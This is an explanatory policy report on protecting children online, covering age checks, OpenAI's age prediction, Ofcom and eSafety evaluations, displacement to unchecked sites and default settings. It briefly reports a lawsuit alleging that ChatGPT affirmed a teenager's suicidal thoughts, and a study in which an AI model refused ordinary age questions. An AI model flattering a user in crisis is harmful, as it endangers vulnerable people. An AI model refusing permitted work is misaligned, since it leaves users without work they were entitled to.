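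None of these rulings concerned an AI assistant. California's design code applies to online services that children are likely to use, which presumably include some assistants. But an assistant writes its own replies, so arguments about hosting other people's speech may not apply.

### Doubts about the harm

Some critics question whether the services that lawmakers target cause much of the harm. Heavy social media use correlates with poor mental health, but this could be because unhappy teenagers use it more. Lueks and colleagues describe an internal Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, in which stressful life events and individual vulnerability predicted overuse better than parental supervision did. Masnick accuses the Ohio judges of relying on horror stories and ignoring evidence that the issue is more complicated. Supporters of the rules reply that precaution justifies acting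 before the science is settled. Better studies could narrow the factual dispute, but how much proof to require before acting is a question of values. The doubts also matter more for a ban on social media than for a rule against chatbots giving children self-harm instructions, because the danger of such instructions is clear without a population study.

### Alternatives to checking everyone

Ambrose (2026) sets out a detailed alternative in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides and other events show a clear need for effective chatbot rules, but argues that lawmakers are copying ideas that failed for social media.

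ITIF mainly proposes a "child flag", a setting that Congress would require operating systems to offer and that parents could switch on when setting up a child's device, or later. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content when it is on. Adult users would not have to do anything, and chatbot companies would not have to collect extra personal information. ITIF also wants better parental controls, digital-literacy education, disclosure of paid content, more research and measures for handling conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts. It opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, legal time limits and a ban on chatbots for all minors.

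The flag would avoid most of the privacy problems of universal checks, and it resembles the device-based methods that Lueks and colleagues prefer. But it protects only children whose parents turn it on. A survey that Lueks and colleagues cite found that about 47% of parents make full use of the controls on their children's smartphones. If most people keep the settings they are given, an opt-in flag would leave many children with the adult product. Lawmakers could require sellers to turn the flag on for any phone sold for a child, though that would miss hand-me-downs and shared computers. Under ITIF's plan, someone would also still have to decide which content the flag should block.

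ITIF's advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" is harder to accept. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The parents who sued OpenAI in 2025 allege that ChatGPT affirmed their son's suicidal thoughts. If they are right, a rule against chatbots agreeing with a child in crisis would address the right problem.

Another proposal is to make the product safe enough for everyone, so that the company never needs to know who is a child. UK data-protection law already allows a version of this. Lueks and colleagues explain that, under the Children's Code, a service that children are likely to use can either treat all its users as children or reliably tell children from adults. A single standard would also protect minors whom an age check mistakes for adults, and would leave no collection of age documents to steal.

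If companies avoided age checks by making one assistant safe for all ages, adults would lose some things they may lawfully want, such as sexual role-play or frank information about drugs. The free-speech objection would then apply to adults as well as teenagers. Tests could help show whether one assistant can be safe for a 13-year-old and still useful to a nurse, but whether adults should give up lawful uses to spare everyone an age check is a value judgment.

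Many of the worst failures are dangerous at any age, so a company can guard against them without asking for a birth date. An assistant should not encourage suicide, for example, whether the user is 14 or 40. The company could then keep age checks for the few features that only adults should have, such as sexual role-play, and adults who never wanted those features would not need to show ID.

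## Can a service tell who is under age?

Even a company that checks age only for a few adult-only features needs a check that works. Services can tell most 9-year-olds from most 40-year-olds, but they have much more trouble telling a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old or a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, which is where the legal limits fall. The number of mistakes also depends on the company's decisions, such as how sure it wants to be before it treats someone as an adult.

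### Documents and bank records

Photo ID matching is a form of age verification. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software looks for signs of forgery and reads the date of birth. The user then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photo on the document to stop a child from using a parent's passport. A bank check relies on the bank's own record instead.

A genuine passport almost never has the wrong date of birth, so most mistakes happen when the software matches the document to the person. It may accept a 15-year-old who borrows the licence of an older sister she resembles, or reject an adult whose photo is nine years old. An adult can also pass the check and then hand the phone to a child, and more accurate matching would not prevent that.

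### Faces

Facial age estimation can estimate a user's age from a selfie without identifying the user. A developer first trains a model on photographs of people of known age. When a user takes a selfie, the software finds the face, the model estimates an age, and the service compares that estimate with its threshold.

Suppliers often report accuracy as a mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites figures from one supplier, Yoti, of 1.2 years for ages 6 to 12 and 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. For a group with equal numbers of teenagers at every age from 13 to 17, a tool that gave 15.5 as every estimate would have an average error of only 1.25 years. The comparison is a little unfair to Yoti, because its software also has to determine from the face that the person is a teenager. Yoti's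 figure is good evidence that its software can tell teenagers from middle-aged adults, but not that it can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. POST also quotes a government warning that, with average errors of one to two years, some 16-year-olds could pass for 18.

Errors also vary by gender, skin tone and ethnicity, according to the UK government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study*, which traced this bias to a shortage of good training and testing data, especially on children. Developers can't easily fix this, because collecting images of children's faces raises ethical and legal problems.

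A service can let fewer minors through by setting a "challenge age" well above the legal limit. Users whose estimated age falls below it have to take a second check, according to the law firm Wiggin. British shops do the same with alcohol under "Challenge 25", asking anyone who looks under 25 for ID although the legal age is 18.

The table illustrates the effect with invented figures. It assumes that the software's age estimates follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age, with an average error of 1.3 years. It gives the share of people who would pass on the selfie alone, on their birthday, if the legal limit were 18.

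| True age | Pass mark of 18 | Challenge age of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11% | 1% |
| 17 | 27% | 3% |
| 18 | 50% | 11% |
| 19 | 73% | 27% |
| 22 | 99% | 89% |

The challenge age stops most of the 17-year-olds who would otherwise have passed. It also sends about nine in ten people who have just turned 18 to a second check, which often means showing a document. This moves the doubtful cases to another method without making the software more accurate, so young adults lose much of the privacy that a selfie was supposed to give them.

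Liveness detection counters a cruder trick, where a child holds a photo of an adult up to the camera. The software checks that a live person is present, for example by prompting the user to turn their head or by detecting screen glare. ID matching also needs this check.

### Behaviour

Age inference usually starts with the date of birth the user enters at sign-up. The service then collects signals from the account and the user's activity, and a model uses them to estimate whether the user is an adult. The model repeats the estimate as more signals arrive. If the model is unsure, or the user does something suspicious such as trying to change their stated age, the service may ask for a selfie or a document.

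A model that estimates age from behaviour has little data on a new account, and it can misjudge people who behave unlike others of their age. A teacher preparing lessons for 13-year-olds may look like a pupil, and a 16-year-old who works late on a business idea may look like an adult. An account shared by a family has no single age to infer. If the company trains its model on stated ages, children who claimed to be adults at sign-up are wrongly labelled as adults in the training data.

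Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) points out that inference can't keep children off a pornography site, because they have to use the site before the model can recognise them. Ofcom expects a service that admits children to protect everyone it hasn't yet found to be an adult, including users who have declared that they are over 18. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, accepts inference as a way to find under-13s who have got past a strong age check, but not as a substitute for one.

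### Where to set the threshold

Most of these systems produce a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it acts. A hypothetical service has 10,000 accounts, 1,500 held by minors and 8,500 by adults. The company can run its classifier at either of two settings.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minors caught | 85% | 95% |
| Share of adults misflagged | 5% | 20% |
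| Minors found | 1,275 | 1,425 |
| Minors missed | 225 | 75 |
| Adults restricted by mistake | 425 | 1,700 |

Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the two settings. The looser setting classifies about 93.5% of accounts correctly and the stricter one about 82%, but a classifier that labeled everyone an adult would be correct for about 85% while protecting no minors.

The company needs to decide how bad each mistake is:

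total cost = (minors missed × cost of missing one) + (adults restricted × cost of restricting one)

The stricter setting catches 150 more minors and restricts 1,275 more adults, or 8.5 for each extra minor. It is therefore better only if missing a minor is more than 8.5 times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult.

An AI assistant may well do more harm by mistaking a minor for an adult than by mistaking an adult for a minor. A missed 14-year-old gets weaker safeguards in a conversation about self-harm, while a restricted adult might only lose romantic role-play until they take a selfie. Most people would probably accept restricting some adults on those terms to avoid missing minors, but they might not if the service closed the adults' accounts and deleted their work. A quick, reliable appeal reduces the harm to restricted adults and so makes stricter screening easier to justify, but each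 appeal also gives minors another chance to pass as adults.

The best setting also depends on what share of a service's users are minors. If only 500 of the 10,000 accounts belonged to minors, the stricter setting would catch 50 more of them and restrict 1,425 more adults, or 28.5 adults for each extra minor. On a homework app where half the users were minors, it would restrict 1.5 more adults for each extra minor. If a regulator required every service to catch the same share of minors, some services would have to wrongly restrict far more adults for each minor caught than others would.

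### Ofcom's check on four social media services

Ofcom tried to find out how well age inference works in practice on four social media services. It asked each company how many users were under its child protections, and took this as the number of users the company believed to be children. It then compared that number with its own estimate, based on several sources, of how many children used the service.

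The companies' numbers did not consistently match Ofcom's estimates, and some were consistently lower. Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users. It told companies to replace age inference or add a stronger method, unless they could show with reliable evidence that their inference was highly effective.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Ofcom's estimates included children who used a service without logging in, while the companies mostly counted accounts. Two of the four companies also said they keep sensitive or harmful content from anyone who is logged out. If those restrictions work, those two services don't need to recognise logged-out children to protect them.

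Comparing totals can also hide mistakes. At the looser setting in the invented example, the service restricts 1,275 minors and 425 adults. A regulator who compared those 1,700 restricted accounts with the service's 1,500 minors would see no shortfall, even though 225 minors had the adult product. A low total is a reason to investigate, but a total that matches the number of minors doesn't show that the service restricted the right people.

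Ofcom did not publish the names of the four services or the figures, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate from its finding. The finding does justify asking the companies for proof. They have the accounts and the models, and could test their predictions on users whose ages they have verified, although people who agree to verify their age may not be typical.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI announced in January that it was introducing its own form of age inference, called age prediction, on ChatGPT's consumer plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, when the user is typically active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, adds the general topics a user talks about. Those topics could help indicate age, since a question about tomorrow's history test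 probably comes from a pupil, but OpenAI has to analyse private conversations to use them.

When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it applies the safer version. That is the right default if wrongly restricting an adult does little harm. It should also help with new accounts, as long as the system treats a lack of history as a reason for doubt.

Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction, not the images. A user who doesn't want to verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on, unless OpenAI has sent a separate notice requiring a check.

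OpenAI's age predictions can change over time, so an account first treated as an adult's may later move to the teen version. This lets the company correct a mistake that a one-off check would leave in place, although the teenager has the adult version in the meantime. But OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. A 14-year-old who persuades an older brother to take the verification selfie could therefore switch off the system that might have caught them. Continuing to run the prediction on verified accounts would close this gap, but it would also mean more monitoring of adults who have already proved their age.

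OpenAI gives no error rate in either document. The phrase "when we are not confident" could describe a cautious system or a lax one, depending on how much confidence the company requires. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know what share of minors it treats as adults and what share of adults it restricts, ideally with separate figures for new accounts and for each year of age.

### Checking for 16 instead of 18

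The UK's planned social media ban moves the boundary to 16, where checks are harder. According to Biometric Update's *UK peers slam Ofcom refusal to require biometric age estimation*, the regulator Ofcom earlier declined to recommend that services set a minimum age, partly because it had limited independent evidence that age-checking technology could reliably tell children of different ages apart.

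Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) identifies four methods that could be highly effective at the new age limit: photo ID matching, bank checks, facial age estimation and digital ID services, which verify a person once and can then confirm their age to many sites. At 18, Ofcom also accepts credit cards, mobile network checks and email-based estimates. *Ofcom names four age checks for the UK’s under-16 social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that these three are excluded at 16 because each only proves that someone is 18. Adults will still be able to use them.

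Facial age estimation can be wrong by several years around age 16, so Ofcom recommends setting a higher "challenge age" and asking anyone who is estimated to be younger than that for another proof of age. In the invented bell-curve example, a challenge age of 18 would send about 89% of people who had just turned 16 and 73% of those who had just turned 17 to this second check.

Proof of age will often have to be a document, and some teenagers don't have one. About 94% of people aged 16 and over in the UK hold a passport or driving licence, but around 150,000 16- and 17-year-olds have neither, according to *UK social media ban* (2026), a report by the Northern Irish news site Love Ballymena. About 90% of the age group have a bank account, which gives some of those without ID another way to prove their age. People without photo ID will probably still have to get it, because Ofcom expects it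 to be needed as a "backstop" for the other methods, as Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026) reports, quoting *The Guardian*.

Ofcom hasn't shown that a camera can distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Its approach falls back on documents to get around this, which disadvantages teenagers who are legally old enough but can't prove it. A free, widely available proof-of-age card would help more of them than a slightly better camera would.

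Some existing users may not need a new check if the service already holds reliable information about their age. *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* (Jackson, 2026) also quotes Ofcom as admitting that no method is "completely robust against circumvention by children". Within a year of the under-16 social media ban taking effect, the regulator will publish a report on how children get round the checks. Inference may still help after sign-up. According to *Ofcom picks four age checks for the UK's under-16 social media ban* (2026), from a website that reviews VPNs, Ofcom sees it as a way to find under-16s who got past the first check.

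### From a tested tool to a working check

An age-checking tool that performs well in tests can still fail once a company builds it into a product. Before Australia's age limit took effect, the government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which tested dozens of suppliers' products. The trial's final report, published in 2025, concluded that age assurance could be private, efficient and effective in Australia, though no single method suited every situation. The trial did not measure what happens when a social network chooses the threshold, decides whom to check and lets a determined 15-year-old try again. Many under-16s in Australia kept their accounts after the limit took effect. This may be because of how platforms used the tools, so it doesn't by itself contradict the trial.

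In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, published in November, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could judge a child's age from a recording. They used recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10 and another 250 aged roughly 8 to 11. They asked each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18 and how old they were, and repeated each question three times.

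The models put these children over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their usable answers, depending on the model and the recording. Both extremes came from OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview, whose rate was 2.5% on clips of about 30 seconds and 42.5% on clips cut to about six seconds. Written words alone were worse evidence than the voice. From transcripts, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each put more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds over 13. This suggests that a few typed sentences are a poor guide to age, although a service that sees months of conversation has far more evidence to use.

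If a service lets users repeat an age check until they pass, the share of children who get through will be much higher than the error rate for a single attempt. In one set of tests with background noise, Gemini wrongly judged a child to be over 13 in 6.1% of answers. But the researchers asked 27 times about each child, and Gemini got 67.9% of the children wrong at least once.

Stewart and colleagues also encountered three faults that produced no warning. A software library corrupted the recordings on their way to Gemini, which still gave confident age estimates, averaging 36.8 years for children whose true average age was 7.4. OpenAI replaced its audio model during the study, and the new one refused to answer any yes-or-no question about age for one group of children. Nvidia's Nemotron gave inconsistent answers on one set of clips, classifying the speaker as over 13 in 39.5% of cases but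 estimating an age over 13 in only 8.9%.

The refusals mattered because a service still has to treat the user as a child or an adult when the model gives no answer. For GPT-4o on the six-second clips, the error rate was 14.7% if the researchers counted every non-answer as "child" and 80.1% if they counted it as "adult". Requiring the model to both answer "adult" and estimate an adult age brought the error below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, but a child who kept trying could still pass.

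All the speakers in the study were under 13, so it can't show how often the models would mistake an adult for a child. The researchers tested general-purpose models, not specialised age-estimation software, and newer models may do better. But no model could tell a speaker's age from a corrupted recording, so a company should test the whole process again each time it changes the model or the software around it.

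Companies' own figures rarely show such problems. The 32 services in Ofcom's July report completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, and on average 57.8% of the users who completed one passed as adults. Nobody can judge that rate without knowing how many of those users were adults. Appeals might show how many adults the checks had wrongly rejected, but many services had no appeal process and only six gave Ofcom data on successful appeals.

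Some services omitted precautions from their age checks. Four of the five social media services that checked users' ages before showing adult content used facial age estimation without a challenge age. Two of the four dating services in the sample had no liveness detection. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who use the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the child-safety duties took effect. Some probably got in, since visitors averaged one to four hours on each app that month, though a visit alone doesn't prove it.

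Of the users they had checked, the four dating services later identified fewer than 0.04% as minors. That could mean the checks were excellent or that the services were bad at noticing children afterwards. The teenagers' visits make the second explanation more likely. After Ofcom raised the problems, the services began to add challenge ages and liveness detection.

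## Do age limits reduce children's exposure or move it elsewhere?

Even an accurate age check protects a child only on the service that uses it. A child who can't get in may give up or find similar material elsewhere (displacement). The best recent evidence on which happens comes from Australia's under-16 limit and age checks on pornography sites in the UK and the United States.

### How Australia is evaluating its limit

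Australian law makes social media platforms responsible for keeping children from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. It doesn't penalise the children or their parents. The law covers only accounts, so a 12-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in. The online safety regulator, eSafety, has listed ten platforms that it believes the law covers: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

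eSafety is also running the official evaluation, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its lead academic partner. In November and December 2025, before the limit took effect, it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. It plans to follow these families for more than two years with surveys, interviews, optional tracking of phone use, and linked education and health records, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*.

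eSafety published the first results in July, in *Early days, early insights* (2026). In March and April, it had surveyed 1,021 of the children and their parents again. The report compares the answers of the 803 children who were still under 16 with the answers they gave before the law. Surveying the same children twice is better than surveying two different groups, but the report has no comparison group. eSafety excluded from its analysis the 218 people in the follow-up who were 16 or 17, whom the law doesn't cover. They would have been an imperfect comparison, since some had only just turned 16, but they could have given some idea of what would have happened without the law.

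Without a comparison group, the law's effects are hard to separate from those of the time of year and the children's age. The first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place during the school year, which eSafety thinks may explain why children reported doing more homework. The children were also a few months older in the second survey. Children tend to open accounts as they grow up, so ownership might have risen without the law, and the limit may have reduced it by more than the measured fall.

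### What changed after three months

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the limit | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
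| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Had used social media without their parent knowing (as a share of those who had used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

eSafety found statistically significant changes on all of these measures, though the effects were generally small. Account ownership fell by about a fifth. Of all the children surveyed, 37% had an account both before and after, which is about seven in ten of the original account holders. Another 13% had lost or given up every account, but most of them still used a restricted platform without one. Only 3% of the children had gone from holding an account to not using any restricted platform in the past four weeks.

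Losing an account might still protect a child who keeps watching, for example by making it harder for strangers to send messages. But it might also remove the account's safety settings. The three-month survey can't settle this because it covered only signs of compulsive use, such as losing sleep to be online, and not harmful content or contact. eSafety planned to cover other harms in a six-month survey in June and July. The published results therefore show how children's access changed, but very little about their exposure.

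Few children had needed to deceive anyone to keep an account. eSafety asked those who still had accounts why, and let them give more than one reason. Half (50.2%) said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said their account already listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% said a check had got their age wrong. Smaller shares said they had deliberately got round a check in some other way or had a parent's help.

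eSafety concludes that the platforms had not put effective checks in place, so the policy had not yet had a real test. As the regulator that enforces the law, eSafety has some interest in blaming the companies, but the children's answers support its conclusion. The explanation also makes a prediction. If the platforms remove most of the remaining accounts and children still see as much harmful material, poor enforcement will no longer be a good excuse.

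The changes in what children and parents believed are more encouraging for supporters of the limit, who had argued that a common rule would free families from pressure to join in. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allow fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. But the share who worried that their child would be left out stayed at about 28%. Beliefs changed more than behaviour, perhaps because of the publicity around the law. They may change back if children notice that their friends are still online. One parent described a 14-year-old who left Snapchat when the law began and enjoyed the break, but went back because the child's friends were still there.

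Displacement is a possible but weak explanation for the rise in messaging. About three in five children used social media daily in both surveys. Girls messaged more often without cutting back on social media, while boys used social media less often without messaging significantly more. If messaging had replaced social media, it should have risen most among the children who cut back. The time of year or the children's age could explain the rise instead. eSafety plans to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them, which would be a much better test of displacement.

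Some children may have tried other platforms. The share using Pinterest, which wasn't on eSafety's list, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and use of Reddit and Kick rose even though both are restricted. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. This is weak evidence that the limits don't push children towards AI, because most children still had access to social media and little reason to look for a replacement.

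The fall in parents' awareness is the clearest of the law's possible harms. It was concentrated among parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds. Among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, the share who didn't know that their child had used social media rose from 35.4% to 49.1%. Children may have started to hide their use, or parents may have assumed that the law had ended it. Either way, a child who gets into trouble may be less likely to get help. Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds also reported fewer arguments about social media, but their children didn't, so the drop may be partly due to parents knowing less.

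Children's sleep, self-esteem, wellbeing and psychological distress did not measurably change. Before the law, 43.8% of the children expected it to affect them negatively and 19.3% positively. Three months later, 19.9% reported a negative effect, 11.5% a positive one and 65.4% none. These results are weak evidence against the expected benefits or harms, because so few children had stopped using the platforms.

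### Why the Australian figures disagree

News reports such as The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* have given a much larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%. The figures come from eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), which describes a single survey of 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds. eSafety ran the survey in January and February, after the law began, so parents had to remember whether their child had an account before it.

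The parents' survey covered younger children and took place earlier, which could explain part of the difference. But parents could report only the accounts they knew about, and the evaluation suggests that many didn't know about their children's accounts. The fall of about 10 percentage points that children reported is therefore a better estimate than the 18 points that parents reported. Both surveys show that most accounts remained. About seven in ten parents whose child had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok said the child still had that account.

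Headlines that more than 80% of teenagers stayed on social media are probably based on the 81.5% in the table, which eSafety also gave in its announcement. That figure includes children as young as 10 and those who only watched without an account. Much of it comes from YouTube, which 73.6% of the children had used in the past four weeks.

Another widely quoted figure is the 4.7 million accounts that platforms had removed or restricted by mid-December 2025. Many children had several accounts, including some they no longer used, so the figure doesn't show how many children were affected. Of the children who had an account before the law, only about a third told eSafety that a platform had shut one down because of it.

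### Pornography and dating sites in the UK

By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had age checks, up from 41 the previous August, according to Ofcom. Another ten blocked UK visitors, and the remaining 26 were open to anyone. All of the top ten sites had checks, but those ten receive only about a fifth of UK visitors to adult sites. Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services.

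The number of top 100 sites with checks has fallen steadily since January 2026, because sites without checks have become more popular. A site that adds a check may lose so many visitors that it drops off the list.

Ofcom tracked 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each between October 2025 and March 2026, using software installed on their phones, tablets and computers with their consent and their parents'. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) reports that 8% opened a pornography site for at least a second, though some may have seen only an age check. Half of those children visited only sites with checks, while the other half, 4% of the whole sample, visited at least one site without a check and probably saw pornography.

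The children visited 257 pornography sites between them. Of these sites, 47% had no age check, and they received 28% of the 4,062 visits. Ofcom left one child out of these totals because that child's use would have distorted them. The child made 1,441 visits, all to sites without checks, and including them would raise the share of visits to unchecked sites to about 47%. Checks may therefore deter many casual visitors but do little for the few children who see the most pornography.

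Ofcom treats the short length of visits, 87% of which lasted less than half a minute, as a sign that children couldn't get in. Visits to sites without checks were often short too, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. On the two most visited of those sites, 58% and 75% of visits lasted less than ten seconds, compared with 41% on Pornhub, which shows nothing until the visitor passes a check.

Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one, which took place before Pornhub had age checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, which suggests that its check worked, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on pornography sites in the first study, all of it on Pornhub. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 sites, nearly half of it on one site without a check. Five children are too few to estimate how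 common this is, and they were also older by the second study. Ofcom changed its methods between the studies, so it can't say whether the share of all children visiting pornography sites rose or fell.

In traffic data for 58 sites, visits fell sharply at those that added age checks in July 2025 and stayed broadly stable on average at the 17 that never did, although most visitors were presumably adults. Ten of the 17 grew, one of them from almost 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. So the 17 sites did not absorb most of the lost traffic, but thousands of other sites could have taken some of it. Some people may have watched less, and others may have used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. In a separate Ofcom survey, 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds admitted using a VPN to reach age-restricted content or features, and the true figure may be higher.

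The share of older teenagers visiting dating apps was the same after the law as before. The samples were small, with 193 teenagers in May 2025 and 118 in December, so the comparison could have missed a fairly large change. Still, there is no evidence here that the checks kept older teenagers away, and displacement can't explain that, because the teenagers were visiting the apps that had checks.

### US state laws and the synthetic-control study

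Unlike the UK and Australia, the United States has age-check laws in some states but not others, which allows comparisons between them. Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check ages in January 2023. Three years later, 25 states had active laws of this kind, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to estimate what the laws changed. No single state is a perfect match for Louisiana, so they used a method called synthetic control. It combines several states without a law into a weighted average, choosing the weights so that the average closely follows the real state's searches before the law. If the two then separate once the law begins, the gap is the estimated effect:

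effect = searches in the real state − searches in the synthetic state

Suppose that a mix of 60% of state A and 40% of state B matches Louisiana well before the law. Afterwards, searches for a site are at 100 in A and 90 in B, so this synthetic Louisiana is at 96. If the real Louisiana is at 48, the law appears to have halved searches. A national change, such as the site becoming less fashionable, would affect A and B too, so it would not count as an effect of the law.

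The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a method that gave the answer they wanted. The results held when they repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, gives the estimates for three months after the laws passed. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%.

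The first two figures are percentages of different starting points, so they don't cancel out. If the compliant site had 1,000 searches and the other had 500, the compliant site would lose 510 and the other would gain about 240. The study is strong evidence that some people moved to a site without checks, but it doesn't show that everyone did.

Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, since regular users can go straight to a site. More importantly, Google's data doesn't separate children from adults. Adults may switch sites to avoid handing over their ID, while a 13-year-old may switch because they can't get into the original site, or may give up. Ofcom cites two other US studies from 2026, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Brown, Davis and Pope, which used actual visits and also found that people moved to sites without checks.

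### Gaming limits in South Korea and China

From November 2011 until the end of 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6am. The ban didn't cover the rest of the internet, and it largely left out mobile games, which became far more popular during that decade. Choi and colleagues (2018) used national surveys of teenagers in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* and found no practically meaningful reduction in internet use.

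China went further, limiting under-18s in 2019 to 90 minutes of online games on most days and banning them from playing at night. In 2021 it cut the allowance to an hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined the 2019 rules in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, using records of more than 7 billion hours of play. After the rules began, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in any given week.

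The records are a good reason not to assume that even a powerful government can reduce children's playing time just by ordering companies to limit it. They don't prove that the Chinese rules failed, though. They didn't identify players' ages, so adults' playing time could have hidden a fall in children's. They also covered only some games and came before the stricter 2021 limit.

### When an age limit works

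The effect of an age limit depends on how much of the market it covers, how well the checks work and how easily children can find a substitute. In a hypothetical example, children spend 100 hours a month with harmful material, 80 of them on services that must check ages, and the checks stop 60 of those 80 hours. If none of the 60 hours moves elsewhere, exposure falls to 40 hours. If half of them move to services without checks, it falls only to 70. If those 30 hours are also twice as harmful as they were on the original services, total harm does not fall.

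Age checks on large pornography sites seem fairly good, and the main weakness is the number of similar sites children can use instead. Ofcom had investigated 88 adult services by July 2026, and most of them then added checks or blocked UK visitors, but there are thousands more. Search engines may offer a quicker way to limit access to the rest, since 62% of the children who visited pornography sites in the tracking study had arrived from a search engine at least once. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom to make sites without age checks harder to find.

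Better checks matter more for dating apps and for Australia's age limit, where many children never had to switch to another service. Displacement may also be weaker on social media once enforcement improves, because children have less reason to move to an unrestricted platform if their friends aren't on it. This no longer applies if a whole class moves together.

Children have little need to use the same AI assistant as their friends, so a strict block on a few well-known assistants could send them to others with weaker safeguards, as seems to have happened with some pornography users. A teen version is less likely to drive children elsewhere, unless they want something it refuses to provide.

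## Do protective default settings change what young people experience?

A safer default protects a teenager only if it works as the company described and stays on. Psychologists were studying why people keep default settings long before Instagram introduced its own for teenagers, but independent researchers have only recently begun to test whether those settings work.

### Why people keep the settings they are given

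Changing a setting takes effort, and people who never open the menu keep the default without deciding to. People may also read the default as advice from whoever chose it, or see it as something they already have and would lose by switching. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call these mechanisms ease, endorsement and endowment. They pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people in total. Each set compared a group that had to opt in with a group that had to opt out.

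On average, making an option the default raised its take-up by 0.68 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. For yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points. If 40% of teenagers would switch on an overnight curfew themselves, a default of average strength would raise that to about 67%, and a third would still have no curfew. The effect varied a lot across the 58 results. Ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default lowered take-up.

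Defaults probably have a weaker effect on a teenager who wants the blocked feature. The 2021 paper *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which defaults had an advantage when people decided quickly but little or none when they took longer. A 17-year-old locked out of Instagram at midnight has a strong motive to find the setting that restores access and plenty of time to look for it.

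Teenagers also get a new chance each night to turn off the curfew. If 5% of those who still had it turned it off for good each week, only about 7% of the original group would have it after a year (0.95^52 ≈ 0.07). Many teenagers would probably never bother, so the decline would slow down. But an experiment that records a single choice, such as Ofcom's on a mock platform, can't show how quickly teenagers turn off a default setting over time.

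### Who can change the setting

The effect of a default also depends on who can switch it off. Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta launched in September 2024, mute notifications from 10pm to 7am. A 17-year-old can turn notifications back on without a parent's approval, unless a parent has set up supervision, while a 14-year-old needs approval. Lawmakers could make the setting mandatory, so that no minor received notifications at night, even if their family wanted them to.

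If teenagers can turn notifications back on, a 17-year-old who is worried about a friend can stay reachable. But the teenagers who lose the most sleep to their phones are probably the most likely to do this. Requiring a parent's approval prevents it only if the parent pays attention and doesn't agree to every request to avoid an argument. A fixed rule doesn't rely on the teenager or the parent, but it treats a 13-year-old who scrolls until 3am the same as a 17-year-old who works late shifts. It also gives both of them more reason to pretend to be adults, so it needs a better age check.

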